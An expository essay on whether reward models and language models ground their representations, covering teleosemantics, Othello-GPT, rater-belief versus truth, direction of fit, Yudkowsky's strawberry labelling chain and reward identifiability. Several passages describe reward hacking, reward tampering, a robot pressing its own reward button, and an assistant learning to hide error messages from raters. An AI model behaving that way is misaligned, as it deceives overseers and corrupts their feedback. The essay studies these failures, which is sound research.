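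Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries about pinning down a single content are misguided if we treat these theories as scientific explanations. They may be right about frogs, since a biologist can explain the tongue strike under any of the three descriptions. The choice of description matters more to a reward designer, because the descriptions apply to different things in the cases that cause trouble.

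### From human text to facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière published the final version of their argument in February 2026. It concerns language models and runs in four steps:

1. People who deal with the world wrote the training text, so a model's internal states can carry information about the world through that text.
2. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy strengthens the states that help the model give accurate answers.
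3. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is.
4. So these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, and therefore represent it.

The first step is easier to defend, since most people's knowledge of enriched uranium is also second-hand. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the form of language often follows the form of events. For instance, "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three actions in the order Caesar performed them.

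Carrying information is not enough to ground a state, as the smoke in the theatre showed. The state also needs the right function, and predicting the next word seems to be the wrong one, because whether a prediction succeeds depends on which word comes next in the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-word prediction the model's proximate function. They argue that training can also give the model a world-involving ultimate function, which it performs by predicting words but whose success depends on the world.

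Their example uses direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model. Judges compare pairs of answers solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely. To fill in the example, suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. One internal state favours "Canberra" because it carries information about Australian government, while another favours "Sydney" because the name often appears near "Australia". The judges prefer "Canberra" because it is the capital, so training strengthens the first state at the expense of the second.

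A model can have states whose function is to track facts even if it still makes things up, just as a frog's detector represents flies even though it sometimes fires at pellets. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this claim to subjects where the preference data emphasised accuracy. They think helpfulness and harmlessness also depend, less directly, on the world, since a recipe that doesn't work isn't helpful.

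Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training should determine whether a model's words are about anything, when most of the model's abilities come from earlier stages. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that ability and reference are separate, since simple animals have states that are about things and an impressive system might have none.

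They accept the stranger consequence that, if a network's randomly set weights happened to match those of a fully trained model, only the trained model would refer to anything. The two would give identical answers, but only the trained one has a history of selection. If they are right, no test of a network's behaviour or inspection of its weights can establish reference without knowledge of how the weights came about.

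Commenting on a post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak raised a different worry. Engineers also tune the internal states of a PID controller, a more refined relative of the thermostat, so that those states guide successful behaviour, and Kryszak asks how this differs from training. A defender of teleosemantics could reply that it need not differ. If engineers kept a controller's settings because they made its internal reading follow room temperature, then the reading represents that temperature, and a lamp under the sensor makes it misrepresent. This would settle the question about the thermostat's sensor, but it would also mean that some very simple devices have representations.

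### The Othello model

Coelho Mollo and Millière claim more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough for grounding, without any fine-tuning on preferences. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 to predict moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The training records listed only the squares played, not the state of the board, so you have to replay every flip to work out who holds a given square.

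Li's team trained a probe, a second small network, which accurately predicted the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this did not impress her because the probe was nonlinear, and a powerful nonlinear probe could work out the board from a compressed list of the moves. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, lacks the power to do this.

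Neel Nanda and colleagues then found directions in the network's activity that linearly encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board. The network therefore uses the encoding, which answers Mitchell's objection about the probe and satisfies the requirement that a system use the information it carries.

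Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that prediction produces such an encoding because it is efficient. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network that keeps track of the situation can predict many different texts with fewer resources than one that memorises them. They concede that Othello is a favourable case because, unlike ordinary text, it has fixed rules and a small set of things to represent. They expect prediction alone to ground states only in limited areas.

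Developers usually build a reward model from a pre-trained language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system that adds image input to an existing language model inherits whatever reference the language model had. By the same reasoning, some of a reward model's states could be about the world before it is trained on any comparisons.

### Truth and what raters believe

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is about the model that gives the answers. They do not extend it to the reward model that scores those answers, and doing so changes the result, because training on comparisons shapes a reward model's states only according to whether they help predict which answer a rater will choose.

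Many people wrongly believe that we lose most of our body heat through our heads. A bare head loses heat roughly in proportion to its size. Asked to compare answers to a question about this, a rater who believes the myth might prefer "yes, so wear a hat" to the correct answer. If the reward model used a state that tracks the truth and puts the correct answer 3 points ahead, the formula for comparisons would give the rater's choice a probability of 5%, and the state would receive a penalty of 3.05. A state that tracks what raters believe and puts the myth 3 points ahead would give that choice a probability of 95% and receive a penalty of only 0.05, so training strengthens the belief-tracking state.

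On most questions raters believe the truth, so both states usually earn the same small penalty. A defender of the truth reading can therefore say that truth explains most of the reward model's success. Raters chose "Canberra" because they believed it, and they believed it because it is true. The frog's case has the same structure, since food kept the frog alive and the food usually came from flies.

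Real judges can only rank answers by what they believe is true, a difficulty that Coelho Mollo and Millière's example avoids by assuming judges who rank answers by their truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) argues for the sceptical conclusion that the features of a pre-trained language model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them "toward human beliefs" as expressed in text and annotations. The paper is about language models, but its conclusion fits reward models even better, since the comparisons train them only to predict annotations.

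The dispute over the frog now has practical consequences. Another example, besides the myth, is a false answer padded with confident wording and invented references. Raters who read it carefully would reject it, but the reward model scores it highly because such wording usually appeared in winning answers. In reward hacking, the language model often learns to produce this padding. The myth corresponds to a scrap of meat dangled on a thread in front of the frog, which is food but not a fly, and the padded answer corresponds to the airgun pellet.

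| If the score represents | Counterpart for the frog | High score for the myth | High score for the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is true | Flies | Error | Error |
| Whether raters would choose it | Food | Correct | Error |
| Confident wording and references | Small, dark, moving things | Correct | Correct |

Anyone who agrees with Millikan about the frog has some reason to choose the middle row, because training kept the state for matching the rater's choice. On that reading, a hacked reward model misrepresents what people would approve of, but a reward model that passes on a popular mistake is working as training shaped it. Neander's approach makes the bottom row a serious possibility, and on that reading even the hacked model correctly represents the feature it responds to.

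The way developers collect labels can change which row is most plausible. If raters must look up each claim before marking an answer, fewer of their mistakes reach the data and facts explain more of the marks. If a program runs the code a model wrote, the reward depends on the result rather than on anyone's belief about the code. Developers also choose among finished reward models, and if they discard those that produce inaccurate assistants, this second round of selection also favours truth.

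*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that none of this guarantees grounding, because language models are connected to the world only through people who supply text and ratings and can alter both as they like. It concludes that such models do not represent the world at all. But a frog's detector keeps its function even when an experimenter fills the tank with pellets. Similarly, the connection through labelling is fallible because people could distort it, but whether a particular reward model has that connection depends on what its raters actually did.

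Different parts of a reward model may also represent different things. A state inherited from the language model may represent heat loss from the head, while the final score represents the raters' likely choice. The reward model would then contain the correct information but still score the myth higher. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest something similar for systems that combine several components, each with its own history.

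### Content from tasks and uses

Patrick Butlin also appeals to selection but puts more weight on the task. *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2023) argues that a system which only performs linguistic tasks cannot represent the objects that language describes. A chatbot that books flights is a better candidate, even if it has never seen an aeroplane, because its success depends on more than words. Butlin relies on social externalism, the view that people can share a concept by taking part in a community that has it. In the philosopher Tyler Burge's example, a patient who believes that arthritis can spread to the thigh still has the doctor's concept of arthritis, which is why the belief is false.

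A reward model that scores essays seems to perform a linguistic task, and by Butlin's standard it would represent only features of text. There is a stronger case that a model scoring a robot's work in the kitchen represents features of the kitchen. If it also shared the human concept "clean", a high score for a dirty kitchen with the lights off would be a mistake about cleanliness, like the patient's mistake about arthritis. Butlin does not discuss reward models, and it is unclear whether fitting a network to people's ratings counts as taking part in their community.

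*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that AI systems, being artefacts, get their functions from the people who design, deploy and use them, not from their training history. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded it only for predicting words. A component's function is whatever it contributes to that job.

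The paper considers an objection from Hurshman that engineers can't intend anything for most parts of a trained network, because they don't know what those parts do. It answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals served that purpose.

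This theory gives the result designers usually want. If a company uses a reward model to score truthfulness, a high score for the myth is an error, however many raters believed it. The theory also handles the network whose weights match by chance, which acquires functions as soon as someone uses it. The paper also points out that researchers who look for representations inside models mostly want to know how well a model will do its present job, which need not be the job it was trained for.

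But whether a score is wrong now depends on who owns the model. If a second company used the same reward model, with the same weights, to forecast which claims the public will accept, its high score for the myth would be correct. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, draws on the philosophy of science to reach a similar position about language models, arguing that these models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct. These views make meaning depend on an interpreter, which Harnad wanted to avoid. A designer may not mind, but the theory only defines what would count as an error and doesn't help the designer find out whether training has produced the right connection.

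A reward model can give a wrong score even when none of its internal states misrepresents anything. Suppose one state tracks the length of an answer, and long answers are usually more thorough. The state helps the reward model do its job by carrying information about length. When a language model pads its answers to exploit this, the reward model scores them too highly, even though the state still represents their length correctly.

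### A borrowed history

Cojocariu accepts that training is a form of selection but argues that the grounding stays with the raters. The frog's detector serves the frog's own needs, whereas training selects a language model's states by the raters' standard. He concludes that the model's history of selection links those states to the world only through the raters.

The history of dog breeding makes this harder to accept as it stands. Breeders selected pointers for showing hunters where the birds were, so the standard of success came from the hunters' wishes. Yet a pointer's state of alertness is surely about the bird. Cojocariu could answer that the dog smells the bird, and he has a second argument of this kind. In that argument, a frog's detector is coupled to the fly because it stops firing when the fly leaves. Fires are part of the causal history of a language model's states, since people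 who had seen fires wrote its training text, but no fire controls those states now.

He compares this with a photograph of a cat, which has a strong causal connection to the cat and preserves the layout of the scene but, in his view, does not refer to the cat. He considers a language model even further from referring, like a computer-generated picture that looks identical but was made without photographing a cat. He also denies that Othello-GPT's board refers to the game, because matching the game's structure is not enough to put it in contact with the game. Coelho Mollo and Millière would object that the photograph meets only half of their theory's requirements, because it does not use its information for anything, whereas Othello-GPT uses its board to choose moves.

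The coupling argument also depends on how the reward model works. Cojocariu's description fits a model that scores an answer using only what it learned in training. But if a model receives a camera image of the kitchen, or the output of a program that has just run, its score changes when the kitchen or the program changes. The contrast with the frog does not hold for such a model, though Cojocariu would still not count this as grounding, for the reasons he gives about cameras.

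If Cojocariu is right, a reward model that prefers the myth does not misrepresent body heat, because none of its states were ever about body heat. Its training selected it to favour text that satisfies people, and it does. When it prefers the padded answer, it fails by the only standard it has, because raters would reject that answer, but that standard concerns text.

### Profiles instead of hooks

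Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks everyone in the debate pictures reference too simply, as a hook joining one representation to one thing. Nobody can inspect such a hook in another person. We judge that someone is talking about Paris because they can tell it from Paris, Texas, accept correction about it, rephrase what they said and continue the conversation sensibly. Rhee calls this organised pattern a referential profile. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory, while language models can at best inherit a derivative profile from the traces that people's use of a word leaves in text.

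Rhee tries to show where in a network such a profile could be. In a layer that computes outputs y from inputs x, each output is a weighted sum, yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, so the weight Wᵢⱼ is how much output i changes when input j increases by one unit. No single weight means "Paris". Its profile is spread over many weights, each of which also serves other profiles. As evidence that some profiles are real parts of the network, Rhee cites a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model brought the bridge into its answers. Rhee treats features for emotions in the same way, and argues that tone and attitude are part of reference too. This would suit a reward for politeness, since politeness is hardly an object that a word could refer to.

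Training on text gives profiles many chances to form. Rhee notes that each prediction adjusts the score of every token in the vocabulary. It raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and lowers each other token's score in proportion to its own probability. A comparison between two replies provides only one contrast, instead of the tens of thousands provided by each token of text. In the example of the student's email, the model at first gave the rater's choice a probability of 73%, so training raises that reply's score and lowers the other's, each in proportion to 0.27. Most of a reward model's profiles therefore probably come from the language model underneath it, and the comparisons mainly determine which profiles affect the score.

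This suggests another description of reward hacking. Rhee explains many of a language model's false statements as the activation of the wrong profile, as when a question about Paris, Texas gets an answer about France. People write about what is true and what is widely believed in noticeably different ways, so a pre-trained model could have a profile for each. A reward model that scores the myth about hats higher than the truth may have linked its score to the profile for common belief. On Rhee's account, that would be a mistake if the reward model could otherwise tell the two apart and respond to correction. The account has no rule for a reward model that does so on some questions and fails on others, as most probably do.

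## The view that reward specification is not a grounding problem

Asking whether a reward model has made a mistake about hats and body heat assumes that its score is supposed to be about something. Some researchers would drop that assumption because they see a reward as a tool for changing behaviour, which needs no meaning. Others accept that goals have meaning but deny that Harnad's problem is what makes them hard to specify. Most of the writers discussed below were not asking whether rewards face the grounding problem, so this section often extends their arguments to rewards.

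### Reward as a tool for shaping behaviour

Among alignment researchers, one objection goes by the slogan that reward is not the optimization target. Textbooks often describe an agent as trying to maximise its reward, but training works whether or not the agent tries to do so. In a common family of methods called policy gradients, the reward only scales each adjustment to the agent:

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a|s)

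Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights and α for the step size. The last factor gives the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. Suppose the thermostat has a single weight, counts only the immediate reward, and turns the heater on with probability sigmoid(θ), which is 50% when θ = 0. It turns the heater on and earns a reward of 1. The last factor is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so with α = 1 the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A reward of 0 would have left the weight unchanged. After training, the thermostat can run in a house where no program computes rewards.

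Defenders of the slogan conclude that a reward function is more like a training schedule, which strengthens some habits and weakens others, than a description of what the designer values. This fits common practice. For example, Li, Klassen and colleagues gave their robot gripper small extra rewards for progress towards each proposition, although nobody wants partial progress for its own sake.

They also conclude that a trained agent usually won't care about reward itself. When a household robot earns rewards for cleaning, training strengthens the routines that led to the cleaning. If those routines didn't involve thoughts about reward, training had no such thoughts to strengthen. The robot may later work out that pressing a certain button delivers reward, but it has no particular reason to press it. Ring and Orseau's ideal planner uses its delusion box because they defined it as a reward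 maximiser, whereas a trained network isn't defined that way. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who reproduced, yet people use contraception.

This second conclusion is less secure than it once was. A network trained by policy gradients may develop its own planner, which could optimize for reward. Language models are also pretrained on text about rewards, so reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about scoring well.

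Theories of human motivation face a similar tension. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on whatever plays the role of reward in people. It must supply signals for learning, so it has to be simple enough for innate signals to provide, but it must also be what a person is trying to achieve. The slogan amounts to dropping the second demand.

A designer who stops treating the reward as a symbol still has to ask what the trained behaviour is about. If a program rewards the robot whenever the camera shows bare worktops, training strengthens whatever produced those images, whether that was wiping the worktops or pointing the camera at the one clean corner. The slogan's defenders similarly argue that selecting agents for high reward also selects for anything that always accompanied it. If the goal in training is the only red object, agents that seek red things do as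 well as agents that seek the goal. This is the weak conclusion of the inheritance argument, that the rewards leave open which objective the system has, and it doesn't depend on treating the reward as a symbol.

### Direction of fit

Another objection starts from the difference between describing the world and trying to change it. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine. If the detective has written "butter", the record is wrong and the detective should correct it. If the man's own list says "butter", he bought the wrong thing, and changing the list would not fix the mistake.

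Searle later made "direction of fit" a standard term for this difference. Beliefs and assertions succeed when they match the world, while desires, intentions and commands succeed when the world comes to match them.

The usual examples in theories of reference, such as the frog's fly detector, are descriptive, whereas an objective has the opposite direction of fit. A dirty kitchen is the reason to act on the goal of a clean kitchen, and doesn't make that goal false. A theory that explains how a state can be wrong about the kitchen may therefore not explain what would satisfy a goal.

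In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière denied that the sub-goals produced by the language model in the robot SayCan, such as finding an apple and picking it up, are on a par with factual statements. They allowed that the standards for satisfying a goal might give the model's states a more complicated kind of correctness, but left the idea for further investigation.

The same text describes an experiment that suggests a partial answer. Hill and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in a simulated room. As the agent explored, it received a sentence naming each unfamiliar object it looked at, such as "This is a dax". The researchers then moved the agent and the objects to random places, told the agent to pick up a dax, and rewarded it for success. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's states refer to objects in its virtual world. The instruction "pick up a dax" has the same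 direction of fit as the shopping list, so they accept a case in which rewarding an agent for achieving goals helps connect a word to a thing.

The two kinds of state may also share concepts. Roy (2005) proposed a framework for robots that covers both "There is a fly here" and "Swat that fly!" The description produces the same internal form in the robot as seeing the fly would, and the command produces a representation that guides the robot's movements towards the goal. If the robot uses the same concept of a fly for both, whatever connects that concept to flies in the description also does so in the command.

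Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, agrees that philosophers have concentrated on descriptions, and offers an account of when a state that shapes behaviour counts as a representation. For Ward, such a directive state is a representation if it contributes specifically to some outcome and could do so through different behaviours. For example, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex that leads it to grasp things can produce grasping through quite different movements, depending on the object's shape and where the hand starts. By contrast, a nerve cell in the spine that makes a muscle contract when it fires is only a trigger, and doesn't represent a command to contract. The word "specifically" rules out states such as those that keep a person balanced while throwing a ball, since they support many other actions too.

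By this test, the thermostat's rule "on below 70°" is a trigger, because it always sends the same command. A state in a household robot would qualify as a representation if it led the robot to wipe, load the dishwasher or call for help, depending on the mess.

It is harder to say which outcome the state represents, because all of these behaviours might lead both to a clean kitchen and to a camera image that looks clean. Ward's condition concerns what a state could bring about, which suggests testing whether the robot still cleans when someone holds a photograph of a spotless kitchen in front of the lens. Without this test, the robot's goal is as ambiguous as the thermostat's sensor reading.

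Reward models have both directions of fit, at different stages. When developers fit the model to comparisons, its predictions work like the detective's record, and training corrects them when they differ from the rater's choices. When developers use the scores to train a language model, the scores work like the shopping list, and the replies have to change to match them. A theory of descriptions therefore applies to the fitting stage, and any error made there becomes part of the objective. A system that tampers with its reward changes the scores instead of its behavior, like a shopper who buys margarine and then changes "butter" to "margarine" on the list.

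### Having a concept and acting on it

One reader of Armstrong's post about the videos of happy humans, *Value extrapolation partially resolves symbol grounding*, thought that the post didn't really solve symbol grounding and was closer to an argument that grounding is not a problem for value alignment. Armstrong's AI can already represent both happy people and videos of happy people, but it lacks something that makes it act on the right one.

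This objection has become stronger as models have improved. A current language model can explain the difference between a happy person and a film of one, or between a polite reply and a long one. A designer may therefore only need to select a concept the model already has, which should take far less information than building it. Suppose a model has a million concepts, each equally likely to be the intended one. Twenty yes-or-no answers that each halve the remaining candidates are enough to find it, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, but twenty such answers could not teach the concept of happiness from scratch.

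But the answers have to separate the candidate concepts. If happy people and videos of them occur together in all of a thousand examples, the examples do not rule out either concept. The intended concept may also be a combination, such as "happy and not drugged". A million concepts form about 500 billion pairs, and finding one of those pairs takes 39 answers.

Another reply to Armstrong suggests building in a preference among the candidates. The AI should treat a rewarding sight as evidence that something good has happened, not as good in itself, so that smiles matter because of the states of mind that cause them. To do this, the AI needs to model how the footage came about and attach value to the hidden causes instead of the images. It should also favour explanations in which the rewards depend on how other agents feel over the explanation that they depend on video files existing, which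 also fits the training data but doesn't involve anyone's happiness.

The suggestion works for the videos but would work badly for a reward meant to track truth. A rater's approval is also a state of another agent's mind, so the same preference would favour "what raters believe" over "what is true". Designers would need to know in advance which kind of cause they wanted. They would also supply the connection to the intended concept themselves, which somebody must do according to the inheritance argument.

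The disagreement is partly about words. Byrnes uses "symbol grounding" for the problem of finding the right concept in a world model and connecting the reward to it. Whatever the problem is called, having a concept doesn't ensure that a system acts on it. A swindler understands honesty but doesn't practice it, and experiments have produced agents that have one concept but pursue another.

The model may also lack the concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network's states need not match human concepts. If so, a model could explain "happy" fluently without having any single internal state for happiness that training could select.

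### Meaning as use

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, denies that language models face Harnad's problem. Gubelmann traces the problem to a theory, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that people think by manipulating symbols in an inner language. Nobody speaks this language, so its symbols need some special source of meaning, whereas ordinary words get their meaning from the conventions of the people who use them. These conventions let English speakers point at an animal and claim "this is a dog", but no convention lets them make a claim with "tkr br drkg".

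The demand for a further link between words and objects comes from what Gubelmann calls correspondence theories of meaning, which hold that a word has meaning because it is matched to something outside language. Gubelmann prefers a pragmatic theory, which holds that meaning lies in the norms for using words correctly. A language model can infer these norms from the patterns they leave in text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that a model's internal vectors need grounding. Gubelmann replies that vectors are not symbols, and that nobody should ask what a model's inner symbols mean without a reason to think it has any. Fodor posited an inner language in humans because people can produce endlessly many sentences and their thoughts are systematically related. Gubelmann saw little sign of either in language models, but accepts that the argument would need rethinking if good reasons for an inner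 language emerged. Models have since become far better at deductive reasoning, which makes that part of the argument less convincing than it was in 2024, though it does not prove that they have an inner language.

Gubelmann also proposes telling philosophical grounding problems from engineering ones by asking whether the problem would vanish if theorists stopped thinking about it as they do. If Bender and Koller's octopus also listened to two islanders who talk only about fighting off bears with sticks, it could give excellent advice about bears without ever having encountered a stick. Anyone who still found something missing would have a philosophical worry, not an engineering one.

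Reward specification is an engineering problem by this test, because a lamp under the thermostat's sensor leaves the house cold whichever theory of meaning one holds.

The pragmatic theory helps with rewards that start as written instructions, since a judge can learn the norms for "polite" from text. It helps less with a bare score, because no community has a convention of using the number 2 to claim that a letter is polite. Part of using "clean" correctly is applying it to clean worktops, so a robot's judge needs more than patterns in text. In workshop slides on the same argument, Gubelmann adds that, on the pragmatist view, a model that has picked up these patterns still doesn't understand meaning.

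### Words whose application people dispute

Shared norms do not settle every use of words such as "fair" and "harm". Suppose two people earn £120 together, one by working eight hours and the other by working four. Some raters think it fair to pay them £60 each, and others prefer £80 and £40. Everyone knows the hours and the amounts, so a better sensor would not resolve the disagreement. If 60% of raters prefer payment by the hour, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A system that always picks the higher score will then choose it every time, though 40% of raters think the equal split is fairer.

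In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates the technical question of how to encode values in AI from the normative question of which values to encode. Gabriel doubts that the technical question can be answered first and the values loaded later, as some people hope, because the two questions are not so independent. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward over time, which suits utilitarianism better than it suits a theory in which no amount of benefit can override rights.

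Learning values from people does not avoid the normative question either. Someone still has to choose which moral expert an AI imitates, or whose behaviour goes into the large dataset it learns from. Gabriel's reason is that facts about what people do or believe cannot by themselves show what anyone ought to do, since people may be mistaken.

Even "what the designer has in mind" can mean several things. Gabriel points out that Wiener wrote about what we really desire, whereas Leike and colleagues wrote about the user's intentions, and that a user can intend something harmful to themselves. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, instead of trying to identify the true moral theory.

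Agreement on a principle would not settle how to specify the reward. If everyone accepted payment by the hour, the reward would have to depend on the hours actually worked, and a time sheet can be wrong as easily as a thermostat's sensor. Disagreement also has limits. Hardly anyone would call it fair to give all £120 to the person who worked less, and a reward model that scored that split highly because of a polite covering note would be wrong by nearly every rater's standard.

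The claim that nothing in the world determines what is fair also needs further argument. Gabriel's remark that people can be mistaken about values suggests that there is something for them to be mistaken about. "Fair" might then refer to it, even if nobody can reliably detect it.

### How far the objections reach

The strong conclusion is that a system trained on rewards has no objective about the world. The shaping argument undermines this, because a meaningless number can still strengthen routines that are about kitchens. The strong conclusion also loses its main support if capable models already have the relevant concepts, and Gubelmann's argument removes one theoretical reason to doubt that they do. Because descriptions and goals differ in direction of fit, a system that failed to ground its descriptions could still have goals. For the same reason, even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are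 right that a system's factual answers can be grounded, its objectives might not be.

None of these arguments refutes the weak conclusion. Existing concepts may reduce the number of serious candidates, which makes it easier to find situations that distinguish them. The dispute over "fair" adds another problem, because the weak conclusion assumes that one of the candidates is the intended one. Where designers and raters disagree about what the word means, they could distinguish every candidate and still not know which to reward.

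## Whether human feedback can single out the intended concept

A designer may find it hard to convey a concept to a learning system even when hardly anyone disagrees about its meaning, as with "strawberry" in contrast to "fair". In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, explains why with the example of an AI that must get a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, one person places objects on the pedestal, some of them strawberries, and another person, the rater, presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. Each press labels the scene as an example of the goal. After training, the AI can make or fetch objects itself.

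The labelling chain starts at the farm and passes through the fruit, the person who carries it to the pedestal, the fruit on the pedestal, the rater's eyes and the rater's judgment before reaching the button. The designer intends the goal to be about the fruit on the pedestal, but the AI could take its goal from another link. The unwanted outcomes below come from Yudkowsky, except the one involving the crate.

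| Link | Goal the AI could learn | Unwanted way to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | An object from a strawberry farm | An empty crate |
| Fruit on the pedestal | A strawberry | None |
| Rater's judgment | An object that the rater thinks is a strawberry | A realistic plastic strawberry |
| Button | Whatever gets the button pressed | A small robot that runs over and presses it |

If the rater never makes a mistake, the last three goals fit every label equally well. When the rater does make mistakes, the goals further down the chain fit better. A goal about the button fits the labels whatever led to the press, including real strawberries, but a goal about strawberries doesn't fit when something goes wrong later in the chain.

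Yudkowsky gives no figures, but a small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the AI has 1,000 labelled scenes. In ten of them the object is a plastic strawberry that fools the rater, who presses the button. Suppose also that the rater's finger slips 1% of the time, which reverses the label. In the other 990 scenes, "it is a strawberry" and "the rater thinks it is a strawberry" predict the same labels, so these scenes favour neither. In each plastic scene, "it is a strawberry" has to treat the press as a slip, which has a probability of 0.01. "The rater thinks it is a strawberry" gives the press a probability of 0.99. Over the ten scenes, the labels favour the rater's belief by

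(0.99/0.01)¹⁰ = 99¹⁰ ≈ 10²⁰ to 1.

When the AI can predict the rater's slips, the labels fit the button better than they fit the rater's belief. In Yudkowsky's example, the rater slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. If ten of the 1,000 labels are slips, and the AI can predict all of them from what is on the floor, the labels favour the button over the rater's belief by a further factor of more than 10²⁰.

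If the data contain no plastic strawberries, the ratio is 99⁰, or 1. The labels then provide no evidence about which concept is right, so the choice depends entirely on the learner's prior, meaning the probability it assigned to each concept before any data.

The calculation assumes that the AI adopts as its goal whatever best predicts the labels, apart from random slips. A more careful learner could keep "it is a strawberry" as its goal and add a separate account of what fools raters. This combination predicts the ten presses as well as the rater's belief does, so the labels still don't show which link in the chain is the goal.

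### What perfect comparisons determine

Some ambiguity in a reward does no harm. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited feedback of various kinds. By their test, the ambiguity matters only if these reward functions lead to different results in the intended use.

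The standard harmless case is potential shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the agent that has to fetch coffee and then reach the office takes one step for each leg, its original rewards are 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the state of having coffee is then given a potential of 2 and every other state 0, the first step earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the second earns 1 − 2 = −1, so the return is again 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. An agent that stops at the coffee machine gains nothing, because it loses 0.2 on every later step and these discounted losses eventually cancel the 1.8. The two reward functions give different rewards for each step but favour the same behaviour.

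The main theorem on comparisons applies when the rater sees everything that happens and chooses between complete runs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with each run's return as its score. Unlimited comparisons then determine the reward function except for shaping and the rewards of events that cannot happen in the training environment. Neither exception affects which policy is best in that environment.

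The result depends on the rater making random mistakes, because how often the rater prefers one run to another reveals the size of the gap between them. For example, a run preferred 95% of the time leads its alternative by more than one preferred 73% of the time. A rater who never erred would reveal only the order of the runs, but the sizes of the gaps also matter whenever an action has uncertain results.

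The ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose a robot learns its reward by watching people take a lift that stops at the kitchen half the time and the hall the other half. A reward of 1 for either floor has the same average as a reward of 2 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall, so both explain the behaviour. In a building where the lift always stops at the hall, the first reward gives 1 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from such behaviour can take any average value wherever the new environment responds differently to an action. Comparing individual runs would distinguish the two lift rewards. But if no plastic strawberry could ever reach the pedestal in training, even unlimited comparisons of training runs would not determine the reward for that outcome.

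### Raters who see only part of the scene

The encouraging theorem assumes that raters see what is really there, so it doesn't cover a rater whom plastic fruit can fool. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software while the rater reads only a log, from which the assistant can hide error messages. Standard RLHF then learns how good each run looks to the rater, which is the average return over everything the rater thinks might have happened. If the rater isn't suspicious enough of a clean log, the assistant learns to hide its failures.

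Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the same events always look the same to the rater. If the policy that looks best to the rater isn't the best one, then it makes raters overestimate its results more than the best policy would, sacrifices real value to avoid looking worse than it is, or does both. A student makes the second mistake by spending a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, with no time left to plan the next week's.

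A natural remedy is to tell the learning system what the rater can see and believes. This is not always enough. Suppose the rater knows that one in ten objects that look like strawberries is plastic, and values a real one at 10 and a plastic one at 0. The sight of a strawberry is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 to the rater. But if a real one were worth 0 and a plastic one 90, the sight would also be worth 9, and the rater would make exactly the same choices. Lang and colleagues describe all the returns that fit the feedback as

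G + G′ + c,

where G is the true return, c is a constant, and G′ is any possible return function that the rater expects to be zero whatever they see. The constant is as harmless as shaping. G′ isn't, and here it lowers the value of a real strawberry by 10 and raises that of a plastic one by 90.

In some environments no such G′ exists, and then a correct model of the rater's beliefs is enough to recover the true return. Small errors in the model cause only small errors in the result. In four tests with a simulated rater, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the rater's limited view found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also point out that nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI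 Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore describes raters' beliefs in terms of features the raters recognise, and studies how to translate between different sets of features.

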